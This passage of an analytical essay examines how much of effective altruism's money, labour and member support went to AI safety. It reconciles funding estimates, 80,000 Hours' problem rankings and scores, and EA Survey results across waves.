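The AI row depends much less on the guesses than on the averaging. The yearly estimates in the previous section average about $38 million for Open Philanthropy's AI giving over those three years, so nearly all of Todd's $40 million is Open Philanthropy money. Although the figure is labeled "2019", it includes a third of the 2017 OpenAI grant and a third of the 2019 CSET award.

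Those three years also include two peaks and only one trough. Open Philanthropy's average would be about $20 million for 2016 to 2018 and about $28 million for 2018 to 2020. If we hold the other rows fixed, AI's share falls to about 6% with the first average and 7% with the second. Removing the OpenAI and CSET grants from Todd's average lowers AI's share to about 3%.

Todd concluded from the table that it "doesn't seem fair to say that EA is dominated by AI". He was clearly right about funding, since AI received less than a quarter of what global health did and about as much as biosecurity. But members distributed their work quite differently, and the movement's leaders wanted AI's share to be much larger.

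### Where Garfinkel's 5% fits

Garfinkel said in 2018 that about 5% of Open Philanthropy's grants went to AI risk. Todd's 10% covers the whole movement, but that doesn't explain why it is higher. Global health has many donors outside Open Philanthropy and AI had few, so AI's share should be higher in Open Philanthropy's own grants than across the movement. On the averages above, AI's share of Open Philanthropy's grants was about 14%.

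The years he looked at are a better explanation. Open Philanthropy was giving between $200 million and $300 million a year from 2017, according to Todd's companion post for 80,000 Hours. Its AI grants in 2018 were about $8 million, or 3% to 4% of that. Without the OpenAI grant, which could reasonably be excluded because OpenAI was a general AI laboratory, the AI programme averaged about $10 million a year from 2016 to 2018, or 3% to 5%. Garfinkel also spoke before the CSET award, which greatly raised Todd's average.

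If he was counting awards rather than dollars, the OpenAI grant would have counted the same as a single scholarship. Either way, his figure is plausible for a typical grant year in that period, while Todd's is plausible for an average that includes the two exceptional grants.

### How the choice of denominator moves the share

The movement's commitment looks quite different depending on what we divide Todd's $40 million figure for AI by.

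| Denominator | $ million | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's whole table, counting Open Philanthropy's global health grants twice by mistake | 496 | 8% |
| Todd's whole table | 416 | 10% |
| Without near-term US policy and scientific research | 362 | 11% |
| Without the $105 million of global health money from outside Open Philanthropy | 311 | 13% |
| Catastrophic risks and other long-term work only | 94 | 43% |

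Todd excluded the Gates Foundation and other donors who don't describe their giving as effective altruist. He acknowledged that this boundary was vague. Including them could add billions of dollars, mostly for global health and climate change, which would reduce AI's share to a percent or two.

Tyler Maule's *Historical EA funding data* (2022) covered a narrower set of causes and a longer period. It counted $2.6 billion in grants since 2012, about 63% of it for global health, compared with Todd's 44%. Maule told a commenter that Todd had apparently used every entry in Open Philanthropy's database, whereas Maule's summary figures left out areas such as criminal justice reform. About 20% of Open Philanthropy's money had gone to such areas. Maule also made no guesses about undocumented donors.

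Removing US policy and scientific research from Todd's table raises global health's share only to 51%, so the filtering can't account for the whole difference. Some of it must come from the years each dataset covers. Maule's data begin three years before Open Philanthropy's first long-term grant and extend into a boom in global health giving. GiveWell raised $293 million in 2020 and $595 million in 2021, including money from Open Philanthropy.

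Open Philanthropy's AI awards reached about $80 million in 2021, twice Todd's figure for 2019. Maule's 2021 total for global health was also about twice Todd's figure, at around $400 million, and Maule thought that total looked low. AI funding therefore hardly moved relative to global health. The two tallies aren't strictly comparable, but they don't support the idea that AI was overtaking global health in dollars by 2021.

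Maule grouped AI with other long-term work, so his summary doesn't give AI's share directly. He said his mapping of Open Philanthropy's 25 focus areas onto a few causes was subjective.

Jacco Rubens's 2025 update of *Historical EA funding data* recalculated the totals from the grant databases of Open Philanthropy, GiveWell, EA Funds and SFF. He included the miscellaneous grants that Maule had left out and converted everything to 2025 dollars. Adjusting for inflation doesn't change AI's share of a single year's grants, because the adjustment scales every cause's dollars by the same factor. It slightly lowers AI's share of the cumulative total, because it gives more weight to the early years, when AI received almost nothing.

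Rubens also handled double counting differently from Maule. Open Philanthropy pays for many grants that GiveWell recommends, so the same money can be in both databases. Maule had removed the duplicates from GiveWell's data. Rubens thought this removed too much where several donors had shared a grant, and removed them from Open Philanthropy's data instead. Mistakes in this step mostly change the total for global health, and therefore the denominator of AI's share.

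Double counting within AI safety is smaller. The Long-Term Future Fund got roughly 40% of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2022, and in 2021 it applied to SFF for another $1 million to $1.5 million. A dollar from Tallinn could be counted twice, first as part of an SFF grant to the Long-Term Future Fund and then as part of that fund's grant to a researcher. But the Long-Term Future Fund's total AI giving was only about 3% as large as Open Philanthropy's.

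*EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026) describes a website that Brian Foerster built to make this kind of work easier to repeat. The site combines the data that major funders already publish, using a script that runs in seconds. Readers soon noticed that some of the smallest "grants" looked like errors in reading the source files, and that Coefficient Giving's grants since September were missing. Foerster fixed both problems within days, but his site can't repair gaps in the funders' own records. Rubens had to withdraw his early observation that effective altruist funding was in steady decline after commenters supplied data from more funders and pointed out that up to half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks might be missing from its database.

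### Did AI money come out of other causes?

Most of the growth in effective altruist giving did not go to AI, at least up to 2019. Todd estimated for 80,000 Hours that effective altruists gave about $160 million in 2015 and about $420 million a year by the end of the decade. AI spending was about $3 million in 2015. Even if all of its rise to $40 million was real growth, AI took only about a seventh of the additional money. Counting Musk's $10 million gift in 2015 raises AI's share of that year's giving to about 8%, not far below its share in 2019.

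Giving to global health also grew. GiveWell's donors outside Open Philanthropy gave about $40 million in 2015 and $80 million in 2019, a slightly larger gain than AI's. Todd observed that GiveWell attracts many donors who won't fund other causes, so most of their money was never available for AI. Musk said he was responding to an open letter from AI researchers, and there is no sign that he would otherwise have given to global health.

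Open Philanthropy's budget is the exception. After growing quickly until 2017, its total giving stayed roughly constant for several years, so giving more to one cause meant giving less to another. Todd wrote that Open Philanthropy had reduced its donations to GiveWell's recommended charities since 2017 because it had decided to allocate more to long-term causes. This is fairly direct evidence that long-term causes displaced those donations, but it doesn't show that the money went to AI straight away. The long-term allocation also covered biosecurity and other risks, and Todd said staff were distributing it more slowly than global health money. Apart from grants to OpenAI and CSET, Open Philanthropy's AI giving showed no clear growth until 2021.

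A good part of the money taken from GiveWell's charities may therefore have stayed invested for a while. Todd estimated that around $46 billion was committed to effective altruism in 2021, of which donors were giving away about 1% a year. Much of that was FTX wealth that vanished in 2022, but even without FTX the donors were far from running out of money. A grant to AI safety in those years probably took more from what Moskovitz and Tuna could give later than from what other recipients got at the time.

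The trade-off may have sharpened since. *AI safety funder bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's donations for 2025 at $400 million, nearly as much as Todd's 2019 estimate for all causes combined. Rubens, asked about the long-term category, looked at Open Philanthropy's grants over roughly the last five years and found more money for AI and about the same for other catastrophic risks. He took this to mean that the AI money was either additional or had come from causes outside that category, but his breakdown could not show which.

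## Career advice, and the people who moved

AI safety received about a tenth of effective altruist money in 2019. In that year's EA Survey, the most involved members reported which problems they were working on, and AI accounted for 18% of the answers, more than any other cause. People had apparently moved further toward AI than money had. By then 80,000 Hours had ranked AI first among the world's problems for about three years.

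### How AI reached the top of the list

80,000 Hours started with global health. Todd's *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* describes how its attention widened to factory farming and then to future generations. It first wrote about catastrophic pandemics in 2014. In 2016 the staff asked what the next change as large as the industrial revolution might be, and decided AI was the most likely candidate. Todd explains the timing by noting that an AI system had mastered the board game Go much sooner than expected and that many AI researchers had begun to predict human-level AI within their lifetimes.

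Todd wrote this years later, but documents from the time support his date. 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) announced a new "problem profile" on AI that April. It described the work as mostly neglected, with total funding "well under $10 million a year", but did not rank AI. 80,000 Hours first published its framework for comparing problems in the same month.

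Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* summarises the 2016 list, in which 80,000 Hours scored ten areas. AI came first, rated more than a thousand times as promising as health in the developing world, which came last. 80,000 Hours labelled AI, promoting effective altruism and research into priorities "recommended", and the other seven areas "sometimes recommended".

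The Go match can't be the whole explanation. The program, AlphaGo, beat one of the world's top professionals in March 2016, about a month before the profile came out. A profile takes a while to research, so the match probably strengthened a view the staff already held. Todd says they had been following the issue for much longer.

A year later, *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence* (Wiblin, 2017) gave the fullest early statement of the case. 80,000 Hours classed this profile as "medium-depth", meaning that staff had interviewed at least five people with relevant expertise and had looked closely at one or more of their main uncertainties. The interviewees it named all already worked on the problem or paid for work on it. They included Bostrom, Tallinn, the director of MIRI and Daniel Dewey, whose full-time job was finding researchers and funding opportunities in the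 field. Wiblin conceded that 80,000 Hours was not the best qualified judge, but said its staff mostly agreed with the more worried experts.

The profile included objections from Robin Hanson, who expected the change to be too gradual and too widely spread for any one actor to gain great influence, and from Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning academic who doubted that anyone could make meaningful predictions so far ahead. Wiblin replied mainly with an analogy to fire insurance, which people buy without being certain that their house will burn down. The analogy gives a good reason to work on the problem, but it is much weaker support for ranking AI above nine other problems. For that ranking, 80,000 Hours relied on its scores.

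### Working through the score

80,000 Hours wanted to know how much good one more dollar or worker would do on each problem. It turned importance, tractability and neglectedness, the tests that Open Philanthropy's staff also apply, into three quantities:

- Scale: the good that would come from solving the whole problem.
- Solvability: the fraction of the problem that people would solve by doubling the effort already going into it.
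- Neglectedness: how large one more dollar or worker is compared with that existing effort.

Multiplying the three quantities gives the good done per extra dollar or worker. 80,000 Hours scored each one on a logarithmic scale, where two points meant a factor of ten, so adding the scores was equivalent to multiplying the quantities.

Wiblin gave AI these scores in 2017:

| Factor | Score | Estimate behind it | What the scale required |
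|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 15 of 16 | 1% to 10% chance of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years | 14 points for removing a 1% risk of extinction, 16 for removing a 10% risk |
| Neglectedness | 8 of 12 | $10 million a year | 8 points for $10 million a year or 100 full-time staff |
| Solvability | 4 of 8 | Doubling the effort would cut the risk by about 1% | 4 points for solving 1% of the problem |
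| Total | 27 | | |

A scale score of 15 is halfway between 14 and 16, which on a logarithmic scale means a risk of about 3.2%. Doubling the effort would remove a hundredth of that risk, or about 0.03 percentage points. If about 100 people were working on the problem, doubling the effort would mean adding another 100, each of whom would lower the chance of catastrophe by about three in a million on average.

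To compare AI safety work with health work, 80,000 Hours treated a one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk as worth 100,000 years of healthy life. On that basis, each new AI safety worker was worth roughly 300,000 healthy years.

Most of the result depends on this exchange rate. Someone who put the risk from AI at 0.1%, well below Wiblin's range, would take three points off AI's score, dividing its value by about 30. If the 2016 gap of over a thousand still held, AI would remain more than 30 times as promising as developing-world health. But someone who valued reductions in extinction risk a thousand times less, compared with healthy years, would take off six points, and AI's lead would mostly disappear. 80,000 Hours described these trade-offs as extremely uncertain. Effective Altruism Concepts noted that readers could change the assumptions in an online quiz and get their own ranking.

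This matters for the charge that people committed to AI safety before the arguments justified it. A reader who accepted 80,000 Hours' view of the long-run future needed only a weak argument about AI to rank it first. Garfinkel's objections lowered his own estimate of the risk tenfold, but a reader could have lowered theirs by as much without necessarily changing the order of the list.

The score is also generous because it treats Wiblin's estimate of the chance of a "serious catastrophe" as the chance of extinction or an equivalent loss of future value, which is how the scale was defined. Some serious catastrophes would be much less bad than that. The solvability estimate is even less certain, because nobody could measure how much risk a doubling of AI safety research would remove. Wiblin said in the same profile that progress might be fast or slow.

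### Why the numbers went away

While still using the method, 80,000 Hours changed which resources it counted. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, the staff stopped counting resources that might help with a problem by accident, because that had proved impractical, and counted only those that people had allocated with the intention of solving it. This tends to make AI safety look more neglected, since a company's work to make its systems more reliable for commercial reasons no longer counts. In principle a lower solvability score should offset this, because doubling the deliberate effort then adds less to the total.

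In a later Forum thread, OmariZi asked why AI ranked above factory farming when the short descriptions of the two looked so similar. Todd replied with the underlying estimates. 80,000 Hours now put the risk of a severe catastrophe from AI at about 10% and spending at about $100 million a year. It still thought that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by about 1%. It rated factory farming as similarly neglected and solvable, but considered the scale of AI 100 to 1,000 times larger, mainly because AI could affect the very long run.

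On the 2017 scale, the new figures would give AI 16 points for scale, 6 for neglectedness and 4 for solvability. The total of 26 is one point lower than before, so an extra dollar would do about a third as much good as before. AI still kept its place at the top. The unchanged solvability estimate is consistent with 80,000 Hours' view that each doubling of resources achieves about as much as the last, but also with nobody having revisited the estimate.

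80,000 Hours eventually stopped publishing scores because its staff had concluded that the rough calculations weren't the main basis for their views, and that the scores looked more precise than they were. It now ranks problems by judgement. One person gathers opinions from staff and outside advisers and decides how to combine them, starting from the previous list. 80,000 Hours says it is fairly sure the order is wrong in at least some ways.

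If the calculations didn't determine the ranking, checking them could not fully test it. The admission also makes AI's long run in first place weaker evidence that it belonged there, because each new list began from the old one and the rankings after 2016 were therefore not independent judgements.

### Did 80,000 Hours push AI too hard?

Around 2019 a member of the EA Forum complained that 80,000 Hours' main advice article had narrowed to recruiting people for AI safety. The article covered global poverty and factory farming together in a couple of sentences, as areas that seemed especially promising to people who didn't think they could or should focus on long-term effects. It treated pandemics as a serious alternative but rated them less pressing than AI.

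The critic thought AI safety was a respectable career and should be funded, but doubted that it should rank above everything else. Researchers had been moving away from the idea of a sudden leap in AI capabilities, yet the movement's leading organisations seemed to have become more confident about the cause. MIRI had stopped publishing much of its work, which made it hard for outsiders to tell whether it was useful. Hardly anyone could do technical safety research, so the advice was of little use to most readers.

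80,000 Hours replied that the critic had misrepresented the article. The article listed nine priority career paths, only two of them directly about AI safety, and said there were many good options it hadn't listed. It also discussed personal fit, which could make a different problem the better choice for a given reader. 80,000 Hours welcomed more debate about AI and said it had already started recording its interview with Garfinkel.

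The reply answers the claim that 80,000 Hours recommended AI alone. It doesn't settle whether the article pushed readers towards AI, because 80,000 Hours could list nine paths and still make clear which problem it considered most important. The reply also counts only paths that involve AI "directly", and a person who enters government or helps to run a research group may well end up working on AI. But two paths in nine is still hard to reconcile with the critic's description of a single, narrow focus.

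80,000 Hours did adopt something close to that focus in March 2025. *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80000_Hours and Bowerman, 2025) announced that the organization would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. The organization thought companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It would keep its older articles online but would probably publish nothing new on subjects unrelated to AGI. Its job board would still list other roles but would be more selective about them.

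Several readers objected. One commenter welcomed the new work but wanted it under a separate name, so that people could still find a careers service covering many causes. Another, who worked on AI full-time, thought the top cause was too uncertain for a central organisation to commit to one. Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours replied that the staff had considered a separate website and might still build one. He thought the change was smaller than the critics did, because 80,000 Hours had said for many years that it put AI first.

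In the announcement, 80,000 Hours and Bowerman also said that the organisation's effort on AI before then had varied over time and between programmes. For example, the one-to-one advising team already favoured people interested in AI, while the podcast covered a wide range of subjects. The organisation therefore ranked AI first for about nine years before it reorganised around AI.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, the top entry on its list used to be mainly about powerful AI developing goals at odds with human interests. The revised list also gives a high rank to the risk that a small group of people could use AI to seize power.

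### Counting the people

The published headcounts don't form a single series, because each one defines the field differently. Wiblin estimated in 2017 that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe. Garfinkel gave the same upper limit in 2018 for people working on the problem from a long-term perspective. The two figures can't show whether the field grew in between, since "fewer than 100" could mean 40 people or 95.

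In August 2022, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Hilton and 80000_Hours, 2022) gave 80,000 Hours' next worldwide figure, about 300 people. Compared with Wiblin's estimate, this implies that the field at least tripled in five years. More recently, 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* put the number of people working on AI alignment and control at around 1,000, with only tens working on many other risks from AI.

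Todd's estimate for 2019, in an article for 80,000 Hours, seems to break this pattern. It put 430 highly engaged effective altruists in AI, more than the worldwide figure for 2022. But the estimate contains a mistake, and it comes from a survey of the movement rather than a count of the field.

The EA Survey asked respondents which problems they were working on and allowed several answers. Todd took the people who rated their own engagement at 5, the highest level, and rescaled their answers to add up to 100%. AI's share was 18%. He multiplied it by his estimate of the number of people at that level, about 2,300, and got 430 people. (His table adds up to 2,357, and he evidently used a less rounded share.) He valued each person's work at $100,000 a year, which he called a total guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten. That made the AI workforce's labor worth $43 million a year, about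 as much as the $40 million in grants.

In October 2021 Todd added a correction at the top of the article, saying that about 2,300 was the number of people at levels 4 and 5 together and that he had mistakenly given it as the number at level 5. He left the rest of the article unchanged, so the figures further down are still 2,300 people at level 5 and perhaps 6,500 at levels 4 and 5.

The original calculation in *EA Survey 2019*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, shows that the correction is right. The survey had 926 respondents at levels 4 and 5. Rethink Priorities estimated that it had reached about 40% of such people, which implies a total of about 2,315. Of the 926 respondents, 456 were at level 5, which implies about 1,140 people at that level in the movement as a whole. The figure of 6,500 covers levels 3 to 5. The text of Todd's article therefore places both groups one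 level too high.

| | Todd's table | Level 5 only | Levels 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 2,357 | 1,140 | 2,315 |
| In AI, at about 18% | 430 | 205 | 415 |
| Value of their work at $100,000 each | $43 million | $21 million | $42 million |
| AI's share of all money and work | 13% | 11% | 13% |

Todd's 430 is therefore about double what it should be for the people he said he was describing. It is close for the larger group named in his correction if level 4 members worked on AI about as often as level 5 members. Todd had checked the level 4 figures and found them very similar, though tilted slightly away from long-term causes, so 415 is probably a little high.

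The larger group suits this purpose better because it includes level 4 as well as level 5. Level 5 describes people heavily involved in the community, perhaps leading a local group or working at an effective altruist organisation. Level 4 describes someone who might have been to an EA Global conference or applied for career coaching. Many of the people whose career changes 80,000 Hours has tracked put themselves at level 4, so leaving them out would miss a good part of what the advice was meant to achieve.

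### What the 2019 estimate measures

Neither 205 nor 415 is a count of full-time researchers. Suppose one person works only on AI, a second divides her time between AI, movement-building and biosecurity, and a third works on animal welfare. Together they give five answers, two of which are AI. Under Todd's method, AI gets 40% of the three people, or 1.2. Two of them work on AI at least part of the time, but the full-time equivalent is probably about 1.3.

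Commenters on *How are resources in EA allocated across issues?*, the Forum copy of Todd's article, raised the same problem. One pointed out that the figures might include generalists whose work only touched on a cause. Another thought that many people in movement-building were volunteers who organised groups part-time, and suggested halving the value of labour in that category, which would slightly raise AI's share of the total.

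The survey also reached people in some causes better than others. A commenter who had experience with animal welfare groups guessed that at many of the bigger groups, fewer than 10% of staff paid any attention to effective altruist material on other subjects, and that far fewer filled in the survey. If that is right, the survey missed much of the animal welfare workforce and exaggerated AI's share of the movement's labour. It would also have missed AI safety researchers who didn't identify with effective altruism, and a worldwide headcount should include them.

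The 40% response rate is reasonably well supported for the movement as a whole. Rethink Priorities compared the number of respondents who said they used the EA Forum with the number of active accounts, and got about 40%. A similar comparison for local groups gave 43%. In a poll of staff at three organisations, 11 of 28 people (39%) said they had taken the survey, but with a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly 60%. None of these checks shows whether people in AI responded at the same rate as everyone else.

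So the 2019 estimate doesn't conflict with the smaller worldwide counts before and after it. Many of the respondents who said they worked on AI probably were students or worked on it only part-time. Of the 456 respondents at level 5, only 202 had jobs at organisations aligned with effective altruism.

The guess of $100,000 a year has a limited effect on AI's share of money and labour combined. One commenter argued for $400,000, reasoning that some people in direct work could have earned enormous salaries elsewhere and presumably thought their work was worth more. On Todd's original numbers, this would raise AI's share from 13% to 16%. Whatever value is used, the share must fall between 10%, AI's share of the money, and 18%, its share of the people. The choice matters much more for global health, which had 44% of the money but only 6% of the people.

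AI's share of members' work (18%) was larger than its share of grants (10%). This difference is more informative than the combined figure because members could choose their own work. The movement's leaders wanted to go further, and at a 2020 meeting weighted towards staff of organisations focused on the long term, they said, on average, that AI should get 28% of all resources.

### From advice to a job

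Career advice took especially long to show up in headcounts of researchers, because they had to train first. Wiblin recommended technical AI safety research to people capable of a doctorate at one of the top 20 programmes in computer science or a similar subject. Someone who read the first profile in April 2016, near the end of a degree, could have applied that winter, started in autumn 2017 and finished around 2022, after the period studied here. Such a person might still have reported working on AI in the 2019 survey.

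Other routes were quicker. A software engineer could join an AI laboratory within months, and policy organisations hired people from a range of backgrounds. Even so, most effective altruists were early in their careers. The average age in the movement was 29, and in the 2020 EA Survey about twice as many people were focused on building skills and connections as were trying to have an immediate impact.

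But most of the fewer than 100 people in the field in 2017 must have chosen it before 80,000 Hours ranked it first. The ranking can't have influenced Paul Christiano's decision to move to Berkeley to learn about AI safety research, which he made several years earlier. Christiano, who later took a job at OpenAI, was Wiblin's own example of a successful career.

80,000 Hours doesn't break down its total of career changes by problem or year, so the total doesn't show how many people moved into AI between 2016 and 2021. Coaching is easier to track than reading, but Rethink Priorities found that only 12% of respondents to the 2019 survey, roughly 300 of about 2,500 people across all causes, had received coaching from 80,000 Hours. The articles and podcast reached far more people, most of whom 80,000 Hours could not track.

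Even a full record of who moved would leave the cause uncertain. In 2016 a student might have read *Superintelligence*, watched the AlphaGo match and heard about new jobs at OpenAI before looking at 80,000 Hours' list. The same events influenced the people who wrote the list. Open Philanthropy's money also paid for both research posts and 80,000 Hours, so advice and vacancies could increase together without either causing the other.

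Advisers' records are also biased because the 80,000 Hours advising team prioritized people already interested in AI. A large share of its clients would probably have entered the field even if the conversations had changed nobody's mind. People who credit 80,000 Hours with their decision may be right, but they can't observe what they would have done without it.

The ranking's history doesn't help separate these influences. AI moved to the top in 2016 and stayed there, and a ranking that doesn't change can't explain why more people entered the field in one year than in another. A better test would compare people 80,000 Hours coached with similar applicants it narrowly turned away, and count how many in each group were working on AI five years later. Without such a test, the dates can show at most that the advice came before many of the moves.

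## What members said mattered most

In November 2015, 37% of EA Survey respondents put global poverty first. Research into how to rank causes ("cause prioritisation") came second with 9.4% (Cundy, 2016, *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*), so AI can't have had more than that. Within about a year, 80,000 Hours was ranking AI above everything else.

Members moved toward AI afterwards, and by 2024 it was level with global health in the survey's ratings. It is harder to tell how much of this shift came from people changing their minds and how much from people joining and leaving.

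### Seven waves of one question

The survey's organisers have asked roughly the same question since 2015. Respondents see a list of causes and rate each from 1 to 5. A 1 means the movement should give the cause no resources, a 3 that it deserves significant resources but fewer than the top priorities, a 4 that it should be a near-top priority, and a 5 that it should be the top priority.

The 2014 survey used a yes-or-no question instead. *What Cause(s) Do You Support?* (Gaensbauer, 2015) listed 332 supporters for AI risks and 579 for poverty. Someone who wanted a little of the money to go to AI would have counted the same as someone who wanted most of it to, so the 2014 figures can't be the start of the series.

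Several of the later results appear only in charts. For those, the table gives a rank or a range, or a dash where neither is possible.

| Wave | People answering | What was new in the question | AI's average rating | AI as top priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | up to 2,352 | Five-point scale | Lowest of the series | At most 9.4% |
| 2017 | about 1,470 | Little change | About 3.0 to 3.5 | 16% |
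| 2018 | 2,455 | Separate entries for biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks | Between 3 and 4 | 23% of men, 9% of women |
| 2019 | 1,687 named a top priority | Extra question forcing one broad choice | Third, behind poverty and cause prioritisation | Third, behind poverty and climate change |
| 2020 | – | Separate entries for movement-building and "broad longtermism" | Level with cause prioritisation, behind poverty | – |
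| 2022 | about 3,000 | Little change | Roughly level with poverty | – |
| 2024 | about 1,850 | Little change | Just under 4, level with poverty | 35% |

The 2017 average is an estimate. About 16% of respondents gave AI a 5, about 29% a 4 and about 6% a 1. The other 49% must have chosen 2 or 3, so the average was between 3.0 (if they all chose 2) and 3.5 (if they all chose 3).

The "top priority" column is less reliable than it looks because some people chose more than one top priority. In 2018, 403 people (16%) did so despite the instruction "Please choose one", according to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*. Some did so again in 2019, and Rethink Priorities calculated each cause's share by dividing by the number of top-priority answers instead of the number of people, which made every share a bit smaller.

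None of the survey's waves was a random sample, because nobody has a list of effective altruists to draw from. The organisers advertise the survey wherever they expect to find them. In 2015 they released it first to the movement's Facebook group alone, as a benchmark for respondents who came in later by other routes. Cundy found no statistically significant difference between these groups in the cause they put first, though they did differ in gender and in how much meat they ate. This is mildly reassuring about 2015, but the mix of respondents may still have changed from one wave to the next.

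A change in the gender mix of respondents could by itself change the share who put AI first. Using the 2018 figures, that share would be about 18% in a sample that was two-thirds men and about 16% in an evenly split sample.

### How steady was the rise?

According to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, the clearest change since 2015 was a steady fall in the rating of global poverty, along with rises for AI risk and animal welfare. Poverty still had the highest average rating of any cause in 2020, by a statistically significant margin, followed by AI and cause prioritisation.

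The share of people who gave AI a 4 or a 5 seems to have risen less steadily. Eve McCormick's *Cause Area Preferences* (2017) reported this share as 62.7% in the San Francisco Bay Area and 44.6% elsewhere. Only 3.7% of respondents lived in the Bay Area, so the overall figure was about 45%. It was between 31% and 48% in 2018, and between 44% and 49% in 2019. Members' support for AI therefore seems to have grown little, if at all, from 2017 to 2019, when Open Philanthropy made its large awards to OpenAI and CSET. By 2024 the share was about 70%.

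Opinion had also shifted earlier, with the share of members who thought AI should get nothing falling from about 16% in the first surveys to about 6% in 2017. Members probably came to accept AI as a cause before many of them favored it. Someone whose rating rises from 1 to 3 has stopped objecting to AI grants but still wouldn't put AI near the top.

Poverty's ratings fell little, and it lost its lead mostly because AI caught up. In 2018, 65% of respondents gave poverty a 4 or 5, and in 2019, 62% did. In 2024, about 70% did, the same as for AI, although by then the results described the cause as global health and poverty.

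The 2022 and 2024 surveys show that the trend continued after the period studied here. In 2022, respondents rated poverty, AI and biosecurity about equally, and in 2024 AI was slightly ahead of global health as a top priority, with 35% against 30%. Support was still broad in 2024, when at least half of respondents thought that each listed cause should get significant resources, according to *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Rethink Priorities' digest of the results. These later surveys don't show what members believed in 2021, when no survey took place. The evidence up to 2020 suggests that members as a whole had not yet put AI first, though 80,000 Hours already had.

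Members' own donations were even further from that ranking. In the 2017 survey, which asked about donations in 2015 and 2016, charities working on global poverty received the most money and organisations working on the far future received the least. McCormick pointed out that the questionnaire listed only two far-future organisations, one of them MIRI, which may explain part of the low far-future total. The twenty biggest donors of 2016 split their money among causes in much the same way as everyone else.

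### Why "long-term future" isn't AI

An extra question in the 2019 survey of effective altruists made people choose one of five broad areas: global poverty, animal welfare, "meta" work (building the movement or comparing causes), the long-term future, and other. Of those who responded, 40.8% chose the long-term future, which covered every kind of catastrophic and existential risk. This figure, rounded to 41%, is sometimes mistaken for the share of effective altruists who favoured AI.

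Rethink Priorities checked which specific causes these people had rated as top priorities elsewhere in the survey. The percentages below show what share of each cause's supporters chose the long-term future when they had to pick one broad area.

| Specific cause rated top priority | Chose "long-term future" |
|---|---|
| AI risk | 85% |
| Other existential risks | 77% |
| Nuclear security | 60% |
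| Biosecurity | 55% |
| Climate change | 46% |
| Cause prioritisation | 35% |
| Improving rationality, decision-making or science | 33% |

Climate change matters most here because slightly more respondents rated it a top priority than AI. If the numbers had been equal, 46 climate supporters would have chosen the long-term future for every 85 AI supporters who did. Some people are in both groups, since respondents could have several top priorities. The 41% still includes a large group whose main concern was climate change and who probably wouldn't expect to be counted as supporters of AI safety grants.

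The category also leaves out about 15% of those who put AI first, because they chose a different broad area. A person can worry about what AI might do to people alive today without holding any special view about the distant future.

The share of members who count as longtermists depends heavily on how the survey words the view. In 2020, 68.5% agreed with an explicit statement of longtermism. In 2022, only 46% agreed that the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good. The second statement was more demanding, and it is very unlikely that a third of the movement's longtermists gave up the view in two years while AI's rating was rising.

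An early dispute over the 2017 results concerned how to group the causes. A reader combined the supporters of AI with those of other far-future causes, counted about 800 people against 600 for poverty, and argued that most effective altruists put the long-run future first. The survey team then discovered that it had published the chart for "near-top priority" instead of "top priority". The correct numbers were 237 for AI and 150 for the rest of the far future, a combined total of at most 387, compared with 601 for poverty. The reader then agreed that the emphasis on poverty was justified.

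### Changed minds or changed members

Average support for prioritising AI can rise without anyone changing their mind. If 450 of a movement's 1,000 members think AI should be near the top of its priorities, and 100 of the other 550 leave, support rises from 45% to 50%. New recruits who already care about AI would have the same effect. In *EA Survey 2020*, Rethink Priorities warned that its own trend line might reflect people who favoured near-term causes dropping out while longtermists joined.

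The best evidence for persuasion comes from people who answered both the 2015 and 2017 surveys. Hurford and Barnett (2017) matched 184 of them anonymously, using scrambled email addresses, and compared each person's ratings.

| Change from 2015 to 2017, out of 184 people | Moved up | Moved down | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, into or out of the top two categories | 36 | 7 | +29 |
| AI, into or out of "top priority" | 24 | 13 | +11 |
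| Poverty, into or out of the top two categories | 9 | 17 | −8 |
| Poverty, into or out of "top priority" | 11 | 35 | −24 |

The split in the first row is unlikely to be due to chance. If people had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least as uneven as 36 to 7 would occur less than once in ten thousand times. The second row is much weaker evidence of a shift, since chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 24 to 13 about one time in ten. The pattern for poverty is reversed, in that few people stopped thinking it was important but a good many stopped putting it first.

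So some members were persuaded, at least in those two years. But the 184 are fewer than 8% of the 2015 respondents, and they were all still involved and willing to fill in another long questionnaire. The comparison can show that people who stayed became more favorable to AI, but it leaves out anyone who quit the movement over AI in 2016, so it can't show how many of those who disliked the change were gone by 2017.

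The 2019 survey asked people whether they now prioritised a different cause from when they first got involved. Of the 1,944 who answered, 42% said yes. Rethink Priorities found that 57% of those who described their earlier priority had started with global poverty, and that about 54% of those who had changed now chose the long-term future as their broad area.

Taken alone, these two percentages are compatible with anything from about a tenth to about half of all switchers having moved from poverty to the long-term future. They don't mean that 54% of the people who left poverty made that move. The survey never asked people which cause they had switched to, so Rethink Priorities inferred it from their current answers. The more detailed answers suggest that people left poverty for a wide range of causes. AI was the most common new top priority among them, though far short of a majority.

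We can still use the results to estimate how much the people in the sample had shifted. Of those who chose the long-term future, 55% had changed cause since joining. They make up about 22% of all respondents, and another 18% or so chose the long-term future and had never changed. The share who started with a long-term cause must have been higher than 18%, because some switchers moved from one long-term cause to another or away from such causes. It would have been about 36% if every switcher who didn't start with poverty had started with a long-term cause. But that counts everyone who began with climate change or animal welfare as a longtermist, so the true figure is probably much closer to 18%. In either case, support among these people had grown to 41% by 2019.

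By contrast, 84% of those who chose poverty in 2019 had never changed cause. Some people who started with poverty stayed with it, but few switched to it from other causes.

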